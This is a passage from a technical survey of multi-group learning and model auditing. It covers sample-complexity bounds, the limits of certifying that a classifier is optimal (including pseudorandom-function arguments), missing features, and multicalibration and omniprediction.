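Less data is enough if, for every group, some model in H makes no mistakes, because a learner can then reject a model for a group after a single mistake. A model that misclassifies 1% of a group has less than a 1% chance of making no mistakes on 500 randomly chosen members of that group. When no model is perfect, the learner may have to distinguish an error rate of 10% from one of 11%, which takes thousands of examples.

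Ardeshir and colleagues prove that about

((d_G + d_H) × log(1/(γε)) + log(1/δ))/(γε)

examples are enough for an error of at most ε on every group with a share of γ or more. They use ERM over all classifiers that agree, on each group, with some model in H. This class can have infinite VC dimension. If every person is a separate group, and H contains only "always yes" and "always no", every possible labeling belongs to the class. ERM still works because the guarantee considers one group at a time, and on any one group the classifier behaves like a single model from H.

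Running this ERM is NP-hard in general. The weighted vote avoids it when each person belongs to at most k groups and a program can list those groups. Okoroafor shows that the weighted vote needs about (d_H + log(k/δ))/ε examples to keep every gain at or below ε, again with at most 2k/ε calls to an ERM oracle for H.

Tosh and Hsu propose an even simpler method, in which the models for all of a person's groups vote with equal weight. They state a theorem that the required data grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but their proof undercounts the possible votes. They count |G| × |H| combinations, but each of the |G| groups can receive any of the |H| models, so there can be up to |H|^|G|. With the correct count, the argument shows only that an amount of data proportional to the number of groups is enough. If the models are imperfect, an equal vote can fail however much data there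 is. Tosh and Hsu construct an example with three groups in which the equal vote always does more than 25 points worse than the best model on one of the groups.

### When the cases are not a random sample

Bergam, Deng and Hsu (2026), in *The price of multi-group transductive learning*, show that serving many groups can raise error much more when the data are not random draws. In transductive learning, the learner sees the features of n fixed cases and the labels of all but one, chosen at random, and must predict the missing label. The price of multi-group learning is how many times higher the error on some group must be than if the learner had to serve only that group.

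For some data sets with K groups, a learner that has to predict well for every group will get at least (K − 1)/2 cases wrong on average in some group when each case is hidden in turn. A learner that only has to predict well for one group would get at most one of that group's cases wrong. Such data sets exist for K up to about √(2n), where n is the number of cases. With 21 groups and 210 cases, for example, the learner that has to predict well for every group would get at least ten cases wrong on average in some group.

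The difficulty comes from labelings that differ in a single case. In the example, each possible labeling of the 210 cases has 20 neighbors that each differ from it in one case, which we call disputed. If a disputed case is hidden, the remaining labels fit both labelings, and any guess is wrong for one of them. The learner therefore makes ten wrong guesses per labeling on average, so some labeling has at least ten. For each labeling, all 20 disputed cases lie in one group. A learner that had to do well only on that group could always guess in favor of the labelings with 20 disputed cases there. Every other labeling has only one disputed case in the group, so the learner would make at most one wrong guess there.

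Bergam and colleagues also prove that the price never exceeds either the number of groups or 2√n, and that there is no price when the groups do not overlap. When the cases are random draws and every group has a perfect model, the price is at most of order log² n, however many groups there are. It can reach order log n if an adversary chooses the group after seeing the data.

### Comparing the requirements

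In every row of the table except the last, the goal is a predictor over which no pair in G and H has a gain above ε. In the last row, the goal is to find a group with an unequal acceptance rate. The numbers leave out constants, most logarithmic factors and the allowed probability of failure.

| Assumption and method | Oracle | Labeled examples | Oracle calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| A list of N groups, with sleeping experts | ERM over H | (d_H + log N)/ε² | N |
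| At most k groups per person, which a program can list | ERM over H | (d_H + log k)/ε² | At most 2k/ε |
| The same, and every group has a perfect model | ERM over H | (d_H + log k)/ε | At most 2k/ε |
| Every group has a perfect model, with no limit on membership | ERM over classifiers that match some model in H on each group (NP-hard) | (d_G + d_H)/ε | 1 |
| No limit on the groups, with a list of updates | Pair oracle | (d_G + d_H)/ε³ | At most 2/ε |
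| No limit on the groups, with the game by Okoroafor | Pair oracle | (d_G + d_H)/ε² | (d_G + d_H)²/ε⁴ |
| M normal features and halfspace groups through the origin | None | M^poly(1/ε) | None |

### What separate oracles can achieve

The table has no row for a learner with separate ERM oracles for G and H and no limit on how many groups a person belongs to. An auditor who uses standard training software for both classes is in this situation. The Max-Cut lemma does not rule out such a learner. Okoroafor asks whether such a learner can reach the 1/ε² rate under a weaker assumption than short lists of groups, or whether some lower bound on oracle calls makes this impossible.

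Restricting a learner to an oracle can increase the amount of data it needs. In multicalibration, a related problem, learners that make only polynomially many ERM calls need 1/ε times as much data as learners with unlimited computing power, for a range of class sizes. Multi-group learning needs no extra data with a pair oracle, but nobody has shown whether it does with separate oracles. Ardeshir and colleagues also leave open whether any algorithm with a reasonable oracle can achieve the faster 1/ε rate for infinite classes of groups. The answer is known only when each person belongs to few groups.

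## What does it show when no certificate can be found?

A valid certificate, however it was found, proves that a classifier is not optimal. A search that finds no certificate proves much less, and how much it proves depends on the method. If CertificateChecker rejects a million pairs, that is strong evidence that none of them has a gain above ε, but it is not evidence about any other pair. An exact search, as in TrainByOpt, covers every pair in its collection C, whereas an alternating search can miss a far better pair in the same classes.

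### Four reasons for finding nothing

The classifier f may be Bayes optimal. Otherwise, there is a group on which another model does better, and the auditor missed this pair because it lies outside the classes searched, the search stopped at a local optimum, or the gain is too small to detect with the available data.

Suppose a complication has three risk factors, and patients have the complication exactly when they have one or all three of them. Half of all patients have each factor, independently of the others. If f predicts "no complication" for everyone, it is wrong half the time. In every group defined by one or two of the factors, half of the patients have the complication, so predicting "complication" for that group does not lower the error. A model that uses all three factors makes no mistakes, but an auditor can miss it even when searching a class that contains it, such as decision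 trees of depth 3. No first split lowers the error, so a program that builds trees one split at a time has no basis for choosing the factors that matter.

The size of the holdout set limits what an empty search can show. With 10,000 holdout cases, the inequality used earlier to check a single pair has a margin of 2.7 percentage points at 95% confidence. For one fixed competing model and all 3.5 billion groups that 20 yes-or-no attributes can define, the margin is 7.2 points. If f has an error of 7%, no pair can gain more than 7 points, so by this worst-case bound an empty search would not rule out any possible gain.

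An auditor can measure how good a search is by planting faults in f and checking whether the search finds them. Suppose f errs on 10% of a group that contains 2% of the population. Reversing f's predictions there raises the error to 90%, so the group and the original f form a certificate against the damaged model, with a gain of 1.6 percentage points. If the search finds most planted faults of this size, its failure to find a certificate against the original f is fair evidence that f has no similar fault. Reversing f's predictions creates errors that a better model avoids, whereas flipping the true labels at random, as in Slice Finder, does not. But the test measures the search only on the kinds of fault that the auditor thought to plant.

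### Why data alone cannot confirm optimality

Searching every possible pair with unlimited computing power would still not settle the matter. Suppose there are N equally likely inputs, f always predicts 0, and the labels arise in one of two ways:

- A new coin flip decides the label each time a case occurs. Every model is wrong half the time, so f is Bayes optimal.
- Somebody flipped one coin for each input long ago and wrote the results in a table, which decides the label of every case. A model that copies the table makes no mistakes, so it has a gain of about 50 points on the group of all inputs.

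An auditor now draws n labeled cases. If no input occurs twice, the auditor sees n different inputs with independent coin flips as labels in both situations. Any procedure will therefore call f optimal equally often in both, so a procedure that is usually right in one is usually wrong in the other.

The n cases form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and the two cases in a pair have the same input with probability 1/N. The chance of any repeat is therefore at most n(n − 1)/(2N), which stays small until n approaches the square root of N. With 20 yes-or-no attributes, N is about a million, and a repeat becomes more likely than not after about 1,200 cases. With 100 attributes, the probability that a million cases contain a repeat is below 10⁻¹⁸.

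Repeated inputs let the auditor tell the two situations apart. With 20 attributes, 4,600 cases contain about ten pairs with identical attributes. If the labels were fresh coin flips, all ten pairs would have matching labels only once in 1,024 times, so ten matches are strong evidence for the table, and therefore that f is far from optimal. The auditor still has no good certificate, because the sample covers only 0.4% of the inputs and a model that copies its labels improves accuracy by only about 0.2 percentage points.

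Lee and Barber (2021), in *Distribution-free inference for regression*, prove a general version of the square-root rule. They study confidence intervals for the average label at a given input that must be valid for every data distribution. Let M be the number of inputs needed to cover most of the population. If M is much larger than n², the intervals cannot shrink toward zero, even if the auditor knows exactly how common each input is. If M is much smaller than n², the intervals can shrink, at best in proportion to M^(1/4)/n^(1/2). For features that vary continuously, such as exact blood pressure, M is infinite, so no amount of data is enough. Real records may be easier to audit than the number of possible feature combinations suggests, because a small share of the combinations may cover most people.

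Assuming that similar patients have similar risks can also help, because their outcomes can stand in for repeats. But the width of the interval then depends on how similar the risks are, and Lee and Barber note that no method can adapt to the degree of similarity when it is unknown.

### Two labels for the same input

For some tasks, an auditor can get repeats by asking for a second label. Suppose two people independently label each photograph, and the aim is to predict what such a person would say. Let m be the error of the Bayes optimal model on a given photograph. The two labels disagree with probability 2m(1 − m). This curve bends downward, so if B is the Bayes optimal model's overall error and d the overall rate of disagreement, d is at most 2B(1 − B). Solving for B gives

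B ≥ (1 − √(1 − 2d))/2.

If the labels disagree on 18% of photographs, B is at least 10%. A classifier with an error of 12% then has no certificate with a gain above 2 points, whatever groups and models anyone tries. (With a finite sample, the auditor has to allow for some error in d and in the classifier's own error.)

Researchers have long tried to estimate B. According to *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (2026), most methods use ordinary labeled cases, while a recent line of work uses soft labels, which are the probabilities that each input has label 1. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (2025) notes that the soft-label methods assumed exact probabilities, which only an oracle would know. Replacing those probabilities with the votes of a few people can give the wrong value for B. If five people label each photograph by flipping a coin,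 B is 50%, but the minority's share of the votes averages only 31%. An auditor who took 31% as the lowest achievable error would look for improvements that don't exist.

A second label is not available for every task. If the label is whether a patient had a complication from an operation, for example, nobody can repeat the operation to see whether the outcome changes.

### An efficient perfect model that nobody can find

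With 100 attributes, the table of coin flips has about 10³⁰ entries, so nobody could store it and use it as a rival to f. *How to Construct Random Functions* (Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali, 1983) showed how to replace such a table with a short secret key.

They start from a generator, a program that stretches k random bits into 2k bits that no polynomial-time program can tell from coin flips. Here is how to compute the label of an input with k yes-or-no features:

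1. Apply the generator to the key, which is k random bits.
2. If the first feature is "no", keep the left half of the result. If it is "yes", keep the right half.
3. Apply the generator to that half, choose a half according to the second feature, and continue through all the features.
4. Use the first bit of the final string as the label.

With 128 features there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ inputs, but computing a label takes only 128 applications of the generator.

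Goldreich and colleagues prove that these labels look random by replacing the generator's output with real coin flips, one level at a time. After k replacements, the function is a table of coin flips. A program that could tell the original function from this table could also tell apart two neighboring stages of this process, though with an advantage up to k times smaller. It could then be used to tell the generator's output from coin flips, which contradicts the assumption about the generator. Such generators exist if some one-to-one functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, which cryptographers commonly assume.

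Suppose f always predicts 0 and the labels come from this function with a random key. A program that contains the key predicts every label correctly, so it forms a certificate with a gain of about 50 points. But no efficient search can find a pair with a gain of even one point. If one could, the auditor could confirm the gain on new cases. With a table of real coin flips, the search would find no such pair, because the labels it has not seen are independent of those it has. Running the search and checking the result would therefore distinguish the function from the table, which no efficient program can do.

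Choosing the inputs would not help the auditor either. Goldreich and colleagues prove that even after querying the function at chosen inputs, an efficient program cannot distinguish the function's value at a new input from a random string.

The obstacle is again computing time. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, gives a standard bound for the case where some model in a finite class H makes no mistakes. Given (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/ε examples, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that every model in H that fits them all has an error of at most ε. If each model is defined by a 128-bit key, about 9,200 examples are enough for an error of at most 1% with 95% confidence. But finding a key that fits them could require trying all 2¹²⁸ keys.

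This differs from the hardness of fitting halfspaces to noisy labels because the labels here contain no noise. Familiar kinds of rules can be hard to find in the same way. In *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant prove that an efficient learner for Boolean formulae or for finite automata would solve cryptographic problems widely believed to be intractable.

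The argument doesn't show how likely a hospital's data are to contain a rule this well hidden, because medical outcomes do not come from a secret key. It does rule out an efficient procedure that certifies optimality on all data, so Globus-Harris and colleagues regard a model that nobody can refute as the best possible outcome of a bias bounty. Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, take a similar view of predicted probabilities. If half of a population is certain to have some outcome and the other half is certain not to, but no efficient observer can tell the halves apart, they consider 1/2 the best feasible prediction for everyone.

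### Missing people and missing features

Globus-Harris and colleagues acknowledge two problems that could remain undetected even if f were proved optimal on the data distribution. One is that the data may not represent a group. Suppose the only patients over 65 in a hospital's records are those who could travel to a clinic, and f misclassifies 5% of them. If 40% of over-65s receive care at home and f misclassifies 30% of those, its true error on the group is 15%, which no search of the hospital's records can reveal.

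An outsider might bring new data on the missing patients, but the organization would have no holdout data to check it against, and the outsider might have picked only the cases where f fails. Globus-Harris and colleagues leave this problem open. The organization could draw its own random sample of these patients, though that takes more work than checking a pair.

An audit can also miss a better model because nobody recorded a predictive feature. Suppose half of a group carries a blood marker, 80% of the carriers have a complication, and none of the non-carriers do. Without the marker, every member looks the same and has a 40% risk, so the best prediction is "no complication" for everyone, with an error of 40%. A model that uses the marker can predict a complication for carriers only, which lowers the error to 10%. Until someone measures the marker, there is no certificate, because neither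 the group nor the competing model can depend on it.

A failed search can still suggest where to look for such features. Globus-Harris and colleagues argue that if a group's error stays high after many people have tried to improve the model, this is evidence that the group needs better data. The strength of that evidence depends on the quality of the search, because error also stays high when the auditors use the wrong classes or too few cases.

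More tests can narrow down the cause. If a model's error on new members of the group keeps falling as developers add training cases, more cases of the same kind will help. If the error has leveled off for several kinds of model, a new feature is more likely to help. The organization can try one by measuring the marker for a few hundred members of the group and training a model that uses it. If this model beats f on other members whose marker is known, the group and the new model form a certificate for the enlarged set of features. A drop in error from 40% to 10% would be obvious with 100 test cases.

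### Training a model that has no certificate in C

A developer can also try to train a model so that no certificate in a chosen collection exists against it. TrainByOpt does this for one loss function. A model that predicts probabilities can meet this condition for many loss functions at once.

Let p(x) be the predicted probability that the label is 1, and let f predict 1 when p(x) is above 1/2. For any competing model h and group g,

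L(f, g) − L(h, g) = E[(h − f)(2p − 1)] + 2E[h(y − p)] − 2E[f(y − p)],

where all three averages are over the members of g. The first term is never positive, because f already chooses the label that p makes more likely. The second is zero if the scores are right on average for the members that h labels 1, which is multiaccuracy. The third is zero if they are right on average for the members that f labels 1, which is a weak form of calibration. If E[h(y − p)] and E[f(y − p)] are both within half a percentage point of zero, h can beat f on the group by at most 2 points.

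Balakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues (2025), in *Panprediction*, extend this idea to nearly all standard losses. An intensive-care doctor may care about the number of wrong decisions, an actuary about the squared error of the probabilities, and each about different patients. A panpredictor is a single score p that serves all of them. For any loss in a given family, the user picks the action that would be best if p were the true probability. On every group g in G, the resulting loss is at most

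(lowest loss of any model in H on g) + ε/√μ(g).

This allowance protects small groups better than the ε/μ(g) in the definition of ε-optimality. When ε is one percentage point and a group makes up 1% of the population, this allowance is 10 percentage points, whereas ε/μ(g) is 100.

Balakrishnan and colleagues prove that a property called step calibration is enough. It concerns the difference between label and score for members of group g whose score is at most v and for whom model h predicts at most w. Averaged over all of g, with the other members counted as zero, this difference must be within ε/√μ(g) of zero for every v, w, g and h. Step calibration is easier to achieve than full calibration, which requires the scores to be right at each separate value. The developer has to choose the groups, models and losses before training, so the guarantee doesn't cover new groups that someone thinks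 of later.

### What such a guarantee leaves out

A model with no certificate in C can still be far from optimal. *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues, 2026) applies the rule from the three-risk-factor example to any number of yes-or-no features. All combinations of features are equally likely, and the label is 1 if an odd number of them are "yes", so the features fully determine the label. If C contains only functions of a single feature, the constant score 1/2 is still perfectly multicalibrated. It is also an omnipredictor, meaning that for every loss in a large family, it does at least as well over the whole population as the best model in C.

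An auditor who looks in the right class can find this rule easily. Each labeled case gives a linear equation about whether a sum is odd or even, and a program can solve these equations by ordinary elimination. With 100 features, slightly more than 100 cases usually determine the rule. No efficient method of this kind exists for the function with the secret key.

Casacuberta and colleagues also prove that an omnipredictor's scores can be wrong on average. In the same example, let the score be 1 when the label is 1, and 1/2 when the label is 0. Every score is at least as close to the label as the constant 1/2 is, so the loss is no higher and the predictor is still an omnipredictor. But the average score is 3/4, and only half of the labels are 1. Lowering every score by 1/4 would halve the average squared error, from 0.125 to 0.0625. The corrected scores and the group of all inputs are therefore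 a certificate under squared error, but one outside C.

A stronger requirement, loss outcome indistinguishability, excludes such scores. The difference in loss between the predictor and any model in C must be nearly the same on the real labels as on labels simulated from the predicted probabilities. Casacuberta and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, this is equivalent to a combination of multiaccuracy and a form of calibration. If a predictor meets this requirement, an auditor could estimate from its scores, without new labels, how much better it is than any model in C.

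### The computation behind the guarantee

A developer can train such a predictor by repeated search and correction, as in Multiaccuracy Boost. For multiaccuracy on groups in G and models in H, each search looks for a pair that makes

E[g(x) h(x) (y − p(x))]

large in size. This is again a joint search over G and H. Casacuberta and colleagues note that the first method for building omnipredictors assumed a weak agnostic learner for C, the same tool that worst-case audits require. Balakrishnan and colleagues' guarantees concern the number of examples, which grows with log(|G||H|) for finite classes. They do not make a search through billions of groups fast.

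The predictor can be fairly small. Dwork and colleagues consider tests for distinguishing real outcomes from ones drawn from the predicted probabilities. They prove that, however complicated the real process is, some predictor of size proportional to s/ε² limits the advantage of every test that a circuit of size s can run on a person's features, outcome and score to at most ε. With ε at 0.05, the factor 1/ε² is 400.

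The requirement is much harder to meet if a test may also query the predictor on people outside the sample, or read its code. Dwork and colleagues prove, under plausible assumptions about computation, that the predictor's size then cannot be bounded by any polynomial in s and 1/ε. They conclude that auditors should be able to query a risk-prediction program, not just see its past predictions. A failed search by an auditor with that access is also better evidence for the model, because the model has withstood tests that could not be run on past predictions alone.
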